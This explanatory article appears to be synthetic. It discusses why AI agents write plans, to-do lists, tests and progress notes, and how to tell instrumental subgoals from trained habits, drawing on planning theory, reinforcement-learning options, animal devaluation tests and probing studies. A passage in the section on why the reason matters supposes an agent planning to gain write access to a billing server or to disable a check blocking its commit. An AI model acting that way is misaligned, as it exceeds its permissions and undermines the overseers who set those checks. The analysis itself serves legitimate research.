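# Plans, task lists and tests that AI agents write for themselves on long tasks, as subgoals or as learned habits

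## What agents write for themselves during long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools and reads the results until it ends the task. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read files, edit them and run commands. Computer-use agents operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. On long tasks, both kinds produce a lot of material besides what the user wanted, such as plans, to-do lists, small test programs, progress notes and saved copies of half-finished work. They often do this without being told to.

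In May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI. The company also estimates that the share of research tasks coding agents finish without human help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

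### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. A program puts the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and the model generates text from it. If the text is a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

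A sentence the model wrote at step 10 can influence step 50 because it is still in the prompt. But every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and a long task can fill it. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This doesn't change notes saved in a file, which is one practical reason for an agent to keep them.

The harness (some developers say "scaffold") is the program around the model. It determines what input the model receives and what the text it writes can do. People use the word loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings; active management of what enters and leaves the context window; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend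 on the model obeying it.

The Codex harness includes a built-in tool for updating a task plan, alongside the tool for running shell commands, so a model that keeps a plan in Codex is using a tool its developers provided. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that harness developers can also change an agent's behavior without changing the model, since an update may alter the tools, the handling of context or the rule for ending the loop. The model and harness are not completely separate, though, because developers reportedly train some models for use with particular harnesses.

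A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including all the reasoning, actions and observations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may end its trajectory with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A to-do list with every item ticked is also part of the trajectory, so it doesn't prove anything about the outcome.

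### How developers train the model

The model inside the harness has usually gone through three stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, including a lot of code. Public code comes with bug reports, test files, to-do comments and messages describing each change, so the model learns from records of how programmers work before it acts as an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to reproduce recorded examples, which for agents are often whole trajectories produced by people or other models.

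In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself. A grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. An outcome reward is a score based only on the final result, such as whether hidden tests pass.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a coding model to work on long tasks. The team started from an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in the same harness that Cursor's customers use. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and the team updated it according to the quality of the solutions. When an attempt was too long for one context window, the model summarized its own progress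 and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries.

A to-do list in a successful attempt therefore gets some of the credit, whether or not it helped. Cursor also trained its model on more than the final result. Among other things, it penalized the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, so training acted directly on the list in this model.

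Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often depend on each other. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on long office tasks and found that it initially rarely completed enough of a task to earn a pass-or-fail reward. They first fine-tuned it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the fraction of the grader's criteria that an attempt met. The model had therefore already learned another model's way of working before reinforcement learning began.

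### A bug fix from start to finish

Suppose that an open-source program exports invoices to a spreadsheet file, and a user complains that an export of 250 invoices has only 200 rows. A coding agent receives the complaint, a copy of the code and access to a command line. When it finishes, tests that it cannot see will decide whether the repair is right. (The example is invented, but the steps are typical.)

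The agent lists the files, opens a couple of them, and then writes this:

1. Find the code that writes the export.
2. Reproduce the missing rows.
3. Fix the code.
4. Test other invoice counts, then commit.

This plan is a to-do list. It puts a short statement of the remaining work into the prompt, where the agent can use it in later steps, after thousands of lines of code and error messages have piled up. Each time the agent ticks off an item and rewrites the list, the updated statement appears at the end of the prompt again. Writing the list doesn't change the invoice program, and the agent's next action doesn't have to match the next item.

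The search finds a function that exports invoices in pages of 100. It calculates the number of pages by dividing and rounding down, so 250 invoices give two pages and the last 50 are left out. Before editing that line, the agent writes a ten-line script that creates 250 fake invoices, exports them and prints the number of rows, which is 200.

That script is an agent-written test, distinct from the tests that came with the project and from the hidden tests that will grade the work. It confirms that the agent has found the right code, and it turns a user's complaint into something the agent can rerun in a second. But it only prints a number and contains no assertion, a statement that makes a test fail when a condition is false. Real agents often work like this, and much of what looks like testing is the agent observing what the program does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for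 LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that the test files agents wrote contained substantially more statements that print values than assertions.

The agent adds one to the page count, reruns the script, and gets 250. If it stopped here, it would submit a fix that resolves the complaint but is still wrong. Item 4 is still open, so it writes a second test that tries 1, 200 and 250 invoices. At 200, the program now writes an empty third page, which leaves a blank row at the bottom of the file. The agent changes the calculation to round up, and all three counts come out right.

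Last, the agent runs the project's existing tests and makes a commit, a labeled snapshot of the code in the project's version history. The commit is a checkpoint the agent can go back to if a later edit breaks something. Anyone who opens the project afterwards, including an agent in a new session with an empty prompt, can also read the label to see what changed. The agent ticks the final item and writes a closing message, and the loop ends. If this were a training run, the hidden tests would now produce the outcome reward.

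Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, divide the work into navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, and note that software developers have followed this sequence for years. Several widely used harnesses include it as a plan in their standing instructions. When the researchers deleted the plan, agents still followed parts of it, though how closely varied by model.

### The same thing at a desktop

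Computer-use agents also write plans and checks for themselves. For example, an agent might have to collect travel costs from three departments' spreadsheets into a summary sheet. It writes a plan in a text file: open each workbook, copy the travel total, enter it in the summary, and compare the grand total with the finance office's figure. It then works through the plan, mostly by clicking and typing and then looking at a new screenshot. The final comparison shows that the summary total is too low, because the agent clicked on the wrong row in one workbook and copied the hotel total instead. This comparison serves the same purpose as the second test did for the invoice program, and the text file serves the same purpose as the to-do list.

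Here too, the harness can cause much of the behavior. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It offers developers an instruction that tells Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state whether the step succeeded, and only then move on. An agent given that instruction will check its work after each step, and someone who saw only its actions might attribute this to carefulness.

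Checks also differ in how much they can catch. In one of the office tasks that Ritchie and colleagues used, a model had to reconcile a library's history books against records in several files. Before the extra training, the model read part of a spreadsheet, saved a list of 44 books, and inspected that list, which could not have shown whether books were missing. After training, it confirmed that two views of the workbook contained the same 347 authors before relying on the data, a check that could have revealed missing books.

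### Four explanations for one list

There are at least four possible reasons why the invoice agent wrote its list, and the list would look the same whichever one was true.

Perhaps the agent chose to write the list because the job had several steps and a list made a correct repair more likely. If so, it would not have written one to fix a misspelled word in an error message. On this account, "reproduce the missing rows" is a subgoal, an intermediate state the agent works toward on the way to a larger goal. It is also an instrumental goal, because the agent pursues it to help with the repair and drops it when it no longer helps.

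The agent may instead have been imitating lists in its training data. Programmers write lists like this one, and so do the agents whose trajectories developers use for fine-tuning. An agent that learned the habit this way would write a list whenever the context looks like a bug fix, whether or not the list helps.

A third possibility is that writing lists is a habit, reinforced because lists accompanied reward during reinforcement learning and so became more frequent. An agent with this habit can write a list without considering whether it would be useful for the task at hand. Cursor's penalty for abandoned to-do items would encourage such a habit fairly directly.

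The simplest explanation for an agent's task list is that its harness required one, which involves no theory about the agent's motives. In one experiment with long coding sessions, Anthropic had a first agent break a product description into a task list and a second agent build the features one at a time, leaving notes and files for later sessions.

These explanations can all be partly true. A model may pick up list-writing from programmers, have the habit strengthened by reward, write lists because a planning tool is available, and still benefit from them. Researchers can distinguish between the explanations with the right interventions, such as removing the instruction or setting a task in which the list is useless.

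There is some evidence that agents don't write tests only because they are told to. Chen and colleagues compared six models in a deliberately minimal harness whose instructions recommend testing edge cases and otherwise leave testing to the model. On the same 500 bug reports, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files in 97.6% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 83.6%, and GPT-5.2 in 2.4%. Because the instructions were the same, most of this difference must come from the models, and so from how their developers trained them. It doesn't show that the models that tested most had judged that testing would help. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking 63.4%, but the models differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't show that the tests were worthless. The count also includes only Python files with test-like names and misses any check that a model typed directly into the command line.

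### Why the reason matters outside the task

None of this makes much difference to the person who wanted the invoice export fixed, but it matters when someone has to predict what the agent will do in an untested situation.

An agent that writes "reproduce the missing rows" because that step serves its task might also write "get write access to the billing server" or "switch off the check that blocks my commit", if those seemed to be the way to finish the repair. These steps would still serve the task, but the agent could come to pursue some of them as terminal goals, for their own sake, and continue after the task no longer requires them. An agent that writes lists out of habit, because programmers do, will probably write them in familiar settings even when they are pointless, and its list-writing gives little reason to expect it to invent new methods in unfamiliar ones. If the harness causes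 the behavior, changing the instructions should largely eliminate it.

Working habits that a model learns on one kind of task can carry over to a very different kind. Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, scheduling and web research, with no software engineering. After this training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its runs on a software repair benchmark, up from 37.5%, and solved 26.3% of the tasks on the first attempt, up from 20.5%.

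A broad habit of checking things could do that, as could a better grasp of what a task requires, but a trick specific to spreadsheets could not. Ritchie and colleagues favor a description in terms of goals, but only as an account of behavior, and they do not assume that the model contains anything like a literal stack of goals. They also studied only one model and one training run, and they acknowledge that more general changes, in persistence or in following instructions, might explain part of the gain.

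## What separates a subgoal from a habit

To decide which explanation fits the invoice agent's list, we need a more exact definition of a subgoal than "a step on the way to something". Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists worked on the idea long before language models existed, and researchers who study rats developed a test for habits that applies fairly well to agents.

### Plans with gaps in them

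The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) developed the planning theory of intention, which treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives the example of a traveler who intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. The traveler needs to decide before Sunday evening, and Bratman calls the demand to fill such gaps in time means-end coherence. The plan also limits the options, because the traveler already intends to meet an old friend that afternoon. This rules out an afternoon limousine and leaves only a cab or a bus after the meeting to consider.

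Bratman argues that people commit to plans in advance because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. A planner who reconsidered every plan at every new fact would lose both benefits, so planners have to stick to their intentions to some degree. For example, someone who arrives at a theater and finds that tickets are more expensive than expected may reasonably go in anyway. Stopping to think might have led to a better evening elsewhere, but the improvement would not have justified the time and effort.

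*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes ways to fill the gaps in existing plans. A filter discards options that conflict with those plans, and an override lets some of them through when circumstances have changed enough. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer save any effort, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. If the invoice agent discovers that all 250 rows are in the file and that a setting in the user's spreadsheet program hides the last 50, that discovery should override "Fix the code", even though the item was sensible when the agent wrote it.

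### Loops and options

*Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of Miller, Galanter and Pribram's 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, observes that everyday plans are rough. For example, a person might decide while brushing their teeth to answer some letters after lunch, and work out the details when they start writing. The chapter also discusses an old objection to theories that rats form a mental map of a maze. According to this objection, a map could explain how a rat knows where the food is, but not why it walks there.

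Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed the test-operate-test-exit loop to link plans to action. TECFA's *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)*, a short teaching page, explains it with the example of hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the nail is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, the carpenter raises the hammer, strikes, and tests again. The loop ends when the nail is flush, so the number of blows depends on the nail. The invoice agent follows the same kind of loop when it edits the code and reruns its script until 250 appears. Ritchie and colleagues describe their office agent with a version they call a goal loop. They reconstructed one successful attempt, a run of only 42 tool calls, as 53 loops nested up to ten levels deep.

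A subgoal needs more than a loop with an exit test, since a thermostat has that too. The loop doesn't test whether the nail is still worth hammering, and reinforcement learning offers a precise way to state that question.

Standard reinforcement learning picks one small action at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added "options", which are courses of action that can last many steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes them as still the most widely used formalism for such actions. An option has three parts:

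- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the option can start
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs
- a termination condition *β*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

The option "open the door" can start wherever there is a door, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and stops when the door is open. For a coding agent, "reproduce the bug" could be an option that starts once the agent has found the relevant code and stops when a script shows the failure.

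An agent can follow each option until *β* ends it, or it can interrupt the option early when choosing again has a higher expected reward. To decide, it compares Q(s, o), the expected future reward from continuing option o in state s, with V(s), the expected reward from choosing afresh in that state. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s) never lowers the expected reward, and raises it if there is any chance that an interruption will occur. In their navigation example, an agent that walked all the way to each landmark needed 600 steps to reach its destination. With interruption, it cut the corners and needed 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

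The interruption rule captures much of the difference between a subgoal and a habit. The same routine looks like a habit if it always runs to its end, and like a subgoal if the agent abandons it once it stops being worth continuing. In the navigation example, checking whether to continue takes almost no extra computation because the agent already has the values. Bratman's theatergoer has to work them out at the door, so some persistence is reasonable there.

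Sutton and colleagues also show how to train an option toward a subgoal by assigning a value to each state where the option may end, such as 1 for the correct hallway and 0 for the wrong one. They assume someone supplies the subgoals and leave open where subgoals come from, which is the main question for language-model agents.

### The devaluation test

Animal researchers divide voluntary behavior into goal-directed actions and habits. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal performs a goal-directed action with a representation of the goal in memory, and performs a habit more automatically, without one. An action can become a habit with enough repetition. While the reward is still good, a rat pressing a lever looks the same whether the press is a goal-directed action or a habit.

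In the 1980s Adams, Dickinson and colleagues began testing whether an animal was acting for a goal or from habit by making the reward unappealing. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then put it off the food. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that the most common method is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. If the rat presses less when it returns to the lever, it was acting for the food, and if it keeps pressing, it was acting from habit.

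In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes before the test, either on the flavor of liquid food they had earned by pressing or on a different flavor. The different flavor controlled for the effect of fullness alone. Presses earned nothing during the test, so the mice couldn't learn then that they no longer wanted the food. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavor they had earned than after eating the other one, so their pressing was goal-directed.

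### Criteria for agents

Together these ideas suggest how an agent should behave if its plan or test is an instrumental subgoal.

If an agent writes a plan, task list or test as a subgoal, it should do so when that is useful, so it should rarely write a reproduction script for a misspelled word. It should revise the subgoal on new evidence, such as finding that rows missing from an export are hidden rather than absent. It should also accept a substitute. If the project already has a test that fails on 250 invoices, the agent should run that test instead of writing another. The agent should stop pursuing the subgoal when the larger goal is met or withdrawn. If the user writes halfway through that the company has dropped the export feature and only needs a closing note on the ticket, the agent should drop the remaining items on its list.

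A habit should depend on cues, which for a coding agent might be the layout of a bug report, a folder named "tests" or a to-do tool in the prompt. If the agent tests out of habit, rewriting a bug report as a chatty message should change how often it tests, even though the bug is just as hard to fix.

Telling an agent that the export feature has been dropped is a devaluation test, but it has a weakness that the rat version lacks. Experimenters can spoil the food without changing the lever or the cage. An agent has to read new text to learn that its goal has lost its value, and that text may itself be a cue to stop. For example, the agent might have learned to stop whenever a message contains the word "dropped". A reasonable control is a message of similar length and tone that doesn't change the feature's value, such as one saying that the company has renamed it. Neither message should mention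 testing, because an agent that stops testing when asked to is only following an instruction.

### When a test is worth writing

Suppose an agent has a patch and could write a test before submitting it. Let p be the chance that the patch is wrong, q the chance that the test then catches the error, r the chance that the agent goes on to repair it, and V the value of a successful task. The test changes the outcome only if all three happen, so its expected gain is p·q·r·V, and the test is useful if this exceeds c, the value of the time and computation it uses.

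When V = 1, q = 0.5, r = 0.6 and c = 0.05, a patch with a 30% chance of being wrong makes the gain from a test 0.09. That is more than c, so the agent should write the test. If the chance is 5%, the gain is 0.015, and the agent should skip it. The break-even point is p = 0.05/0.3, or about 17%.

This predicts more than "test when unsure". If the agent has no edits left, r is zero, and a test is pointless however doubtful the patch. If the script would only print a number that the agent can't judge, q falls. At q = 0.2 the gain for the riskier patch is 0.036, and even that test isn't worth writing. (The formula leaves out faulty tests, which can lead an agent to break a correct patch.)

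An agent's testing can be instrumental even if the agent never does this calculation or gets the threshold wrong, as long as its testing changes in the right direction when p, q, r or c changes. The agent also has to act on its own estimate of p, so an overconfident agent will skip tests it should have written, and its testing can still be instrumental. Too little testing on hard tasks is therefore at least as much evidence of bad judgment as of habit.

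### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of the invoice agent's list come apart when a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| What the researcher changes | Instrumental subgoal | Imitated habit | Reinforced habit | Harness requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes trivial but is worded the same | Mostly disappears | Stays | Stays, unless training penalized wasted steps | Stays |
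| The wording changes but the difficulty doesn't | Stays | Weakens as the task looks less like the demonstrations | Weakens as the task looks less like the training tasks | Stays |
| A cheaper means to the same end is available | Agent switches to it | Agent mostly keeps to the copied form | Agent mostly keeps to the rewarded form | Agent keeps to the required form |
| The user withdraws the larger goal | Stops | Tends to run on | Tends to run on | Depends on the instructions |
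| The harness no longer asks for it | Stays where it helps | Stays in familiar settings | Stays in settings like those in training | Disappears |
| Earlier training checkpoints are compared | Follows usefulness more closely as the model's judgment improves | Already present before reinforcement learning | Grows during reinforcement learning | No particular pattern |

The two habits are hard to tell apart in a finished model. The last row is the most useful for distinguishing them, but it requires training checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training, and outsiders often can't get these. Even with checkpoints, reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that began as imitation, and such a model would show both patterns.

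### Where the distinction gets blurry

Real behavior can mix subgoals and habits. In Bratman's account, people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They rely on habits of noticing problems, so even a model planner acts partly from habit. An agent may likewise decide to write a test because the patch looks risky, then fill it with boilerplate it always uses. The criteria still work if the researcher applies them to one behavior at a time, since writing the test may be a subgoal while its layout is a habit.

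Another objection is that a habit can be a good policy that the agent learned in advance. Suppose half of an agent's patches have a 30% chance of being wrong and half have a 5% chance, with the other numbers as before. Always testing has a net gain of 0.04 on each risky patch and a net loss of 0.035 on each safe one, for an average gain of 0.0025. Testing only the risky patches gains 0.02 on average, but the agent has to work out which ones they are. If doing so reduces the payoff by more than 0.0175 per task, the agent does better to test everything without thinking about it. Bratman defends some human habits on similar grounds, arguing that not reconsidering can be reasonable on a given occasion if the habit behind it serves the person well enough in the long run.

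I think of this less as an objection to the distinction than as a reason not to treat "habit" as an insult.

Subgoals and habits lead to different behavior when conditions change. If safe patches grew to two thirds of the work, always testing would lose 0.01 per task on average. An agent that weighed each case would then test less, while one acting from habit would keep testing every patch until someone retrained it.

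The hardest problem in telling a subgoal from a habit is that behavior may not distinguish them. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, as the usual account predicts, rats with 16 training sessions pressed a lever less once the food had lost its value, and rats with 31 sessions did not. But rats with only two or eight sessions didn't press less either, and they had hardly had time to form a habit. It took a further test, with a second, unfamiliar lever, to tell the early stage from the late one.

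An agent that keeps testing a dropped feature may still be pursuing a subgoal, having missed the message that the feature was dropped or concluded that the company will want it back. An agent that stops may be acting from a habit learned from demonstrations in which agents stopped. A detailed enough set of habits triggered by cues could reproduce any finite list of experimental results. That explanation becomes less plausible as the experiments move further from the training data, but behavior alone never quite rules it out.

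### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside the model could help, because a subgoal should correspond to something in the model's computation that comes before the action and guides it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their criteria, drawn largely from Bratman, were that the state should form before the action, allow different means of carrying it out, and last until the action is finished.

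The researchers' prompts listed two to four small operations, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, for the model to program in order. They found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text, whose combined output encoded the next operation. They inserted this output into a separate run of the same model, whose prompt did not include the task, and asked it which operation was under way. It answered correctly about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time when it came from the indentation, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the operation began. Inserting the same output into a program in another language made the model carry out the operation there, with different code.

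The model kept rereading the task description and comparing it with the code so far, rather than carrying the subgoal forward in one continuous state. When the researchers swapped what a wider set of 250 heads read from the description, the model switched to the other task's next operation about 94% of the time. Swapping the heads' record of progress had the predicted effect about 57% of the time, against 3% for randomly chosen heads. If agents reread their own to-do lists in the same way, those lists would be part of what keeps them on course during a long task, but the experiment used only descriptions that the researchers had written.

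This is good evidence that a model can represent its next step abstractly and act on it, but much weaker evidence that it chose the step for its usefulness, because the prompt supplied the subgoals. Sen Sharma and colleagues also report that models of this size did not reliably persist when they met obstacles. Finding another way past an obstacle is one of the better signs of a subgoal.

Imitation can also produce such representations, so finding a subgoal represented inside a model doesn't rule out imitation as its source. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model trained only to predict recordings of goal-directed behavior, without subgoal labels. Simple classifiers (probes) could identify the current subgoal from the model's internal activity with about 50% accuracy from the middle of the network onward,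 compared with 30% earlier in the network.

Other work limits what can be concluded from a probe. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a model's upcoming words in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies in any of the three models. Exact words are hard to predict, though, and a model might represent "write a test next" without having settled on the words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover a rough map of a grid world from an agent's internal activity, including the agent's position and destination. The agent's moves broadly fitted the map.

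A good fit doesn't show that the agent uses the map. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that changes what the model does. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds a stricter requirement for planning, drawn from work by Hanna and Ameisen, that altering the representation should change both the future target and the steps that prepare for it. For the invoice agent, altering an internal representation of the planned repair should change both the reproduction script and the eventual edit.

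An internal version of the devaluation test would give stronger evidence. Researchers would have to find the model's estimate of how likely its patch is to be wrong (p in the formula) and lower it without changing the prompt. If the agent then stopped writing the test, a new cue in the prompt could not be the reason. This would avoid the main weakness of the behavioral version, where the information that changes the test's value is also a new cue.

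## How plans, to-do lists and checkpoints are produced

Agents write many of their plans because a developer asked for them, often in a tool description that users rarely see. It therefore makes sense to read a model's prompt before studying its internals.

### What a to-do tool asks for

When the model sends a list to a to-do tool, the harness just stores the list and usually displays it. Most of the tool's effect comes from its description, which the harness puts in the prompt so that the model knows when and how to use the tool.

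LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, publishes a description of its to-do list tool, `write_todos`, that instructs the model to use it only "if you think it will be helpful in staying organized". LangChain considers a list appropriate for a task with three or more distinct steps, for a request that contains several tasks, when the user asks for one, or when early results may change the plan. The model should skip the tool for conversation and for anything it can do in fewer than three trivial steps.

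Such rules complicate one of the tests for a subgoal. An agent that writes a list for the invoice bug but not for a misspelled word may be judging when a list is useful, or it may only be following the three-step rule in its prompt. One way to find out is to change the threshold to six and see whether the agent stops writing lists for three-step tasks.

A call to the tool lists the items and marks each one as pending, in progress or completed. For the invoice bug, the first call would list all four steps, with "Find the code that writes the export" in progress and the rest pending. After the agent found the faulty page calculation, a second call would mark that step completed and "Reproduce the missing rows" in progress. LangChain tells the model to update each status as it works, add tasks it discovers, and delete those that no longer matter. It also tells a model that gets stuck to leave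 the item open and add a new one describing the obstacle.

OpenAI introduced `update_plan`, the equivalent tool in Codex, in the code change *Initial planning tool (#1753)*. OpenAI instructed the model to submit a plan at the start of the task and to keep exactly one step in progress until everything was done. In *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, it told the model never to move an item straight from pending to completed, and to explain any change of plan. The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* tells the model to skip the plan for roughly the easiest 25% of tasks. If the model does make a plan, it must mark every item as done, blocked or cancelled before it stops, and give a reason for any item that is blocked or cancelled. A Codex agent that closes out its list may therefore just be following instructions.

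Some of this planning is for the user's benefit. In a GPT-5.1 prompt that Tech Dev Notes published, OpenAI tells the model that the tool displays its steps to the user and helps show that the model has understood the task. A plan can do that even if it doesn't change the agent's work, so an experiment that finds no effect on success rates wouldn't show that the plan was pointless.

Both companies also try to keep the model from treating the list as a substitute for the work. LangChain reminds the model that ticking off the last item does not answer the user, and OpenAI tells it not to finish with only a plan unless the user wanted one. OpenAI also advises developers to remove any request that the model announce a plan up front, because such requests can make it stop before the work is complete. This probably happens because a message to the user ends the Codex loop.

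### Keeping the list in view

Anthropic notes that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills up, a problem known as context rot. A to-do list written 200 steps ago may still be in the prompt but have little effect.

Claude Code's original tool, TodoWrite, dealt with this almost by accident, because Claude had to rewrite the whole list to change one item, which put the list back at the end of the prompt. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), rewriting the list wasted tokens and risked losing data when several agents worked together. Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with separate tools for creating, reading, updating and listing tasks. An update now needs only an item's number and new status, so Claude doesn't see the full list again unless it requests it or the harness inserts it.

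Codex stores the plan separately from the conversation. When it shortens a long conversation, it also gives the model a summary of the plan, as *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) explains. Without this summary, an agent can lose track of which steps it has finished and repeat them.

Harnesses can also repeat the list on a schedule. *Seeing Like an Agent* (Shihipar, 2026), written by a member of the Claude Code team, reports that early models needed a to-do list to stay on track and still often forgot what they had to do, so the team inserted a reminder every five turns. Later models didn't need the reminders, which had started to get in the way because Claude took them to mean that it had to stick to the list instead of changing it.

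Here the harness caused the failure that Bratman and colleagues warned about, a plan that is too hard to override. Someone who watched Claude work through an outdated list, without knowing that the harness kept reminding Claude of it, might have called the behavior a habit. The devaluation test has the same problem. If the user drops the export feature but the next reminder still contains "Fix the code", the agent has received two conflicting messages, so continuing is not good evidence of habit.

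Shihipar gives another reason for replacing TodoWrite. Claude Opus 4.5 had become much better at using subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts, and these subagents needed a way to coordinate their work. The list was becoming a way for agents to share information more than a memory aid for one agent.

### Files that outlast a session

An agent that starts a new session with an empty prompt can't see the to-do list it wrote in an earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and nobody remembers the previous shift. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions, it tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context with a feature half built and undocumented. Later in a project, an agent starting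 a new session would see that much of the work existed and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a special prompt. The agent then wrote a script that sets up the project, a progress log called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of more than 200 features, and made a first commit. One feature was that a user can open a new chat, type a question and see a response. Each entry included steps for checking the feature and a field that marked it as failing, which made it harder for a later session to declare the project finished too early.

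Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, set out the routine for every later session:

1. Read the progress log.
2. Run the setup script and a quick test, to make sure the application still starts.
3. Pick one feature that is marked as failing.
4. Build it, and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
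6. If any features remain, start another session.

Prabaker and Wilson, who both work at Anthropic, add that the team stored the feature list as JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

The commits in step 5 are the checkpoints. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a project lasting several days in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma recommends instructing the agent to commit after every meaningful unit of work, to run the tests before each commit, and never to commit code that breaks a passing test. The commits protect the work if the time on a shared computer runs out, and they let Mishra-Sharma follow progress from a phone.

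The agent used a progress file called CHANGELOG.md as its memory. Mishra-Sharma considers the record of failed approaches especially important, because later sessions would otherwise repeat them. An entry might record that one method couldn't handle the equations and which method replaced it. Commits don't usually preserve this information, since an abandoned approach may leave no trace in the code.

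The resulting trajectories look like the work of a conscientious engineer, as Anthropic intended when it took the practices from what good software engineers do every day. A resemblance to human work therefore doesn't show that an agent learned these practices from its training data.

### Notes without a request

The best-known example of an agent keeping notes unasked comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved Devin's planning performance by 18%. The new model also managed its own work so differently that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. One difference, summarized by Balic in *Proactive Agent State Externalization*, was that the model wrote notes to files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md without explicit prompting.

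An instruction in Devin's prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the model could have learned the behavior in another harness. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), a social media thread about Cognition's findings, guesses that Anthropic trained Claude Code's way of working into the model. This guess fits what is known about how companies train agents. Cursor trains its model in the harness its customers use, and Prabaker and Wilson describe a cycle in which developers use the harness to compensate for a model's weakness, train the model to overcome it, and then remove the compensation. By the end, the model no longer needs the instruction that first produced the behavior.

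The file names also suggest imitation. A changelog normally tells a program's users what has changed between versions, and the model used this form for notes on its own work, though a copied form can still serve a purpose. If writing notes is a subgoal, the agent should write fewer when the whole task fits easily in its context window, and it should reread them after losing part of its history. Cognition observed that the model writes notes unprompted, but this doesn't show whether it does either of these things.

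The closest evidence outside coding comes from Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), in which different Claude models played Pokémon with a folder for saving notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. It had 31 files, which mostly recorded what other characters said, and two of them were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files sorted into folders. One file held lessons from its failures, such as how to defeat an opponent before it could use a sleep attack.

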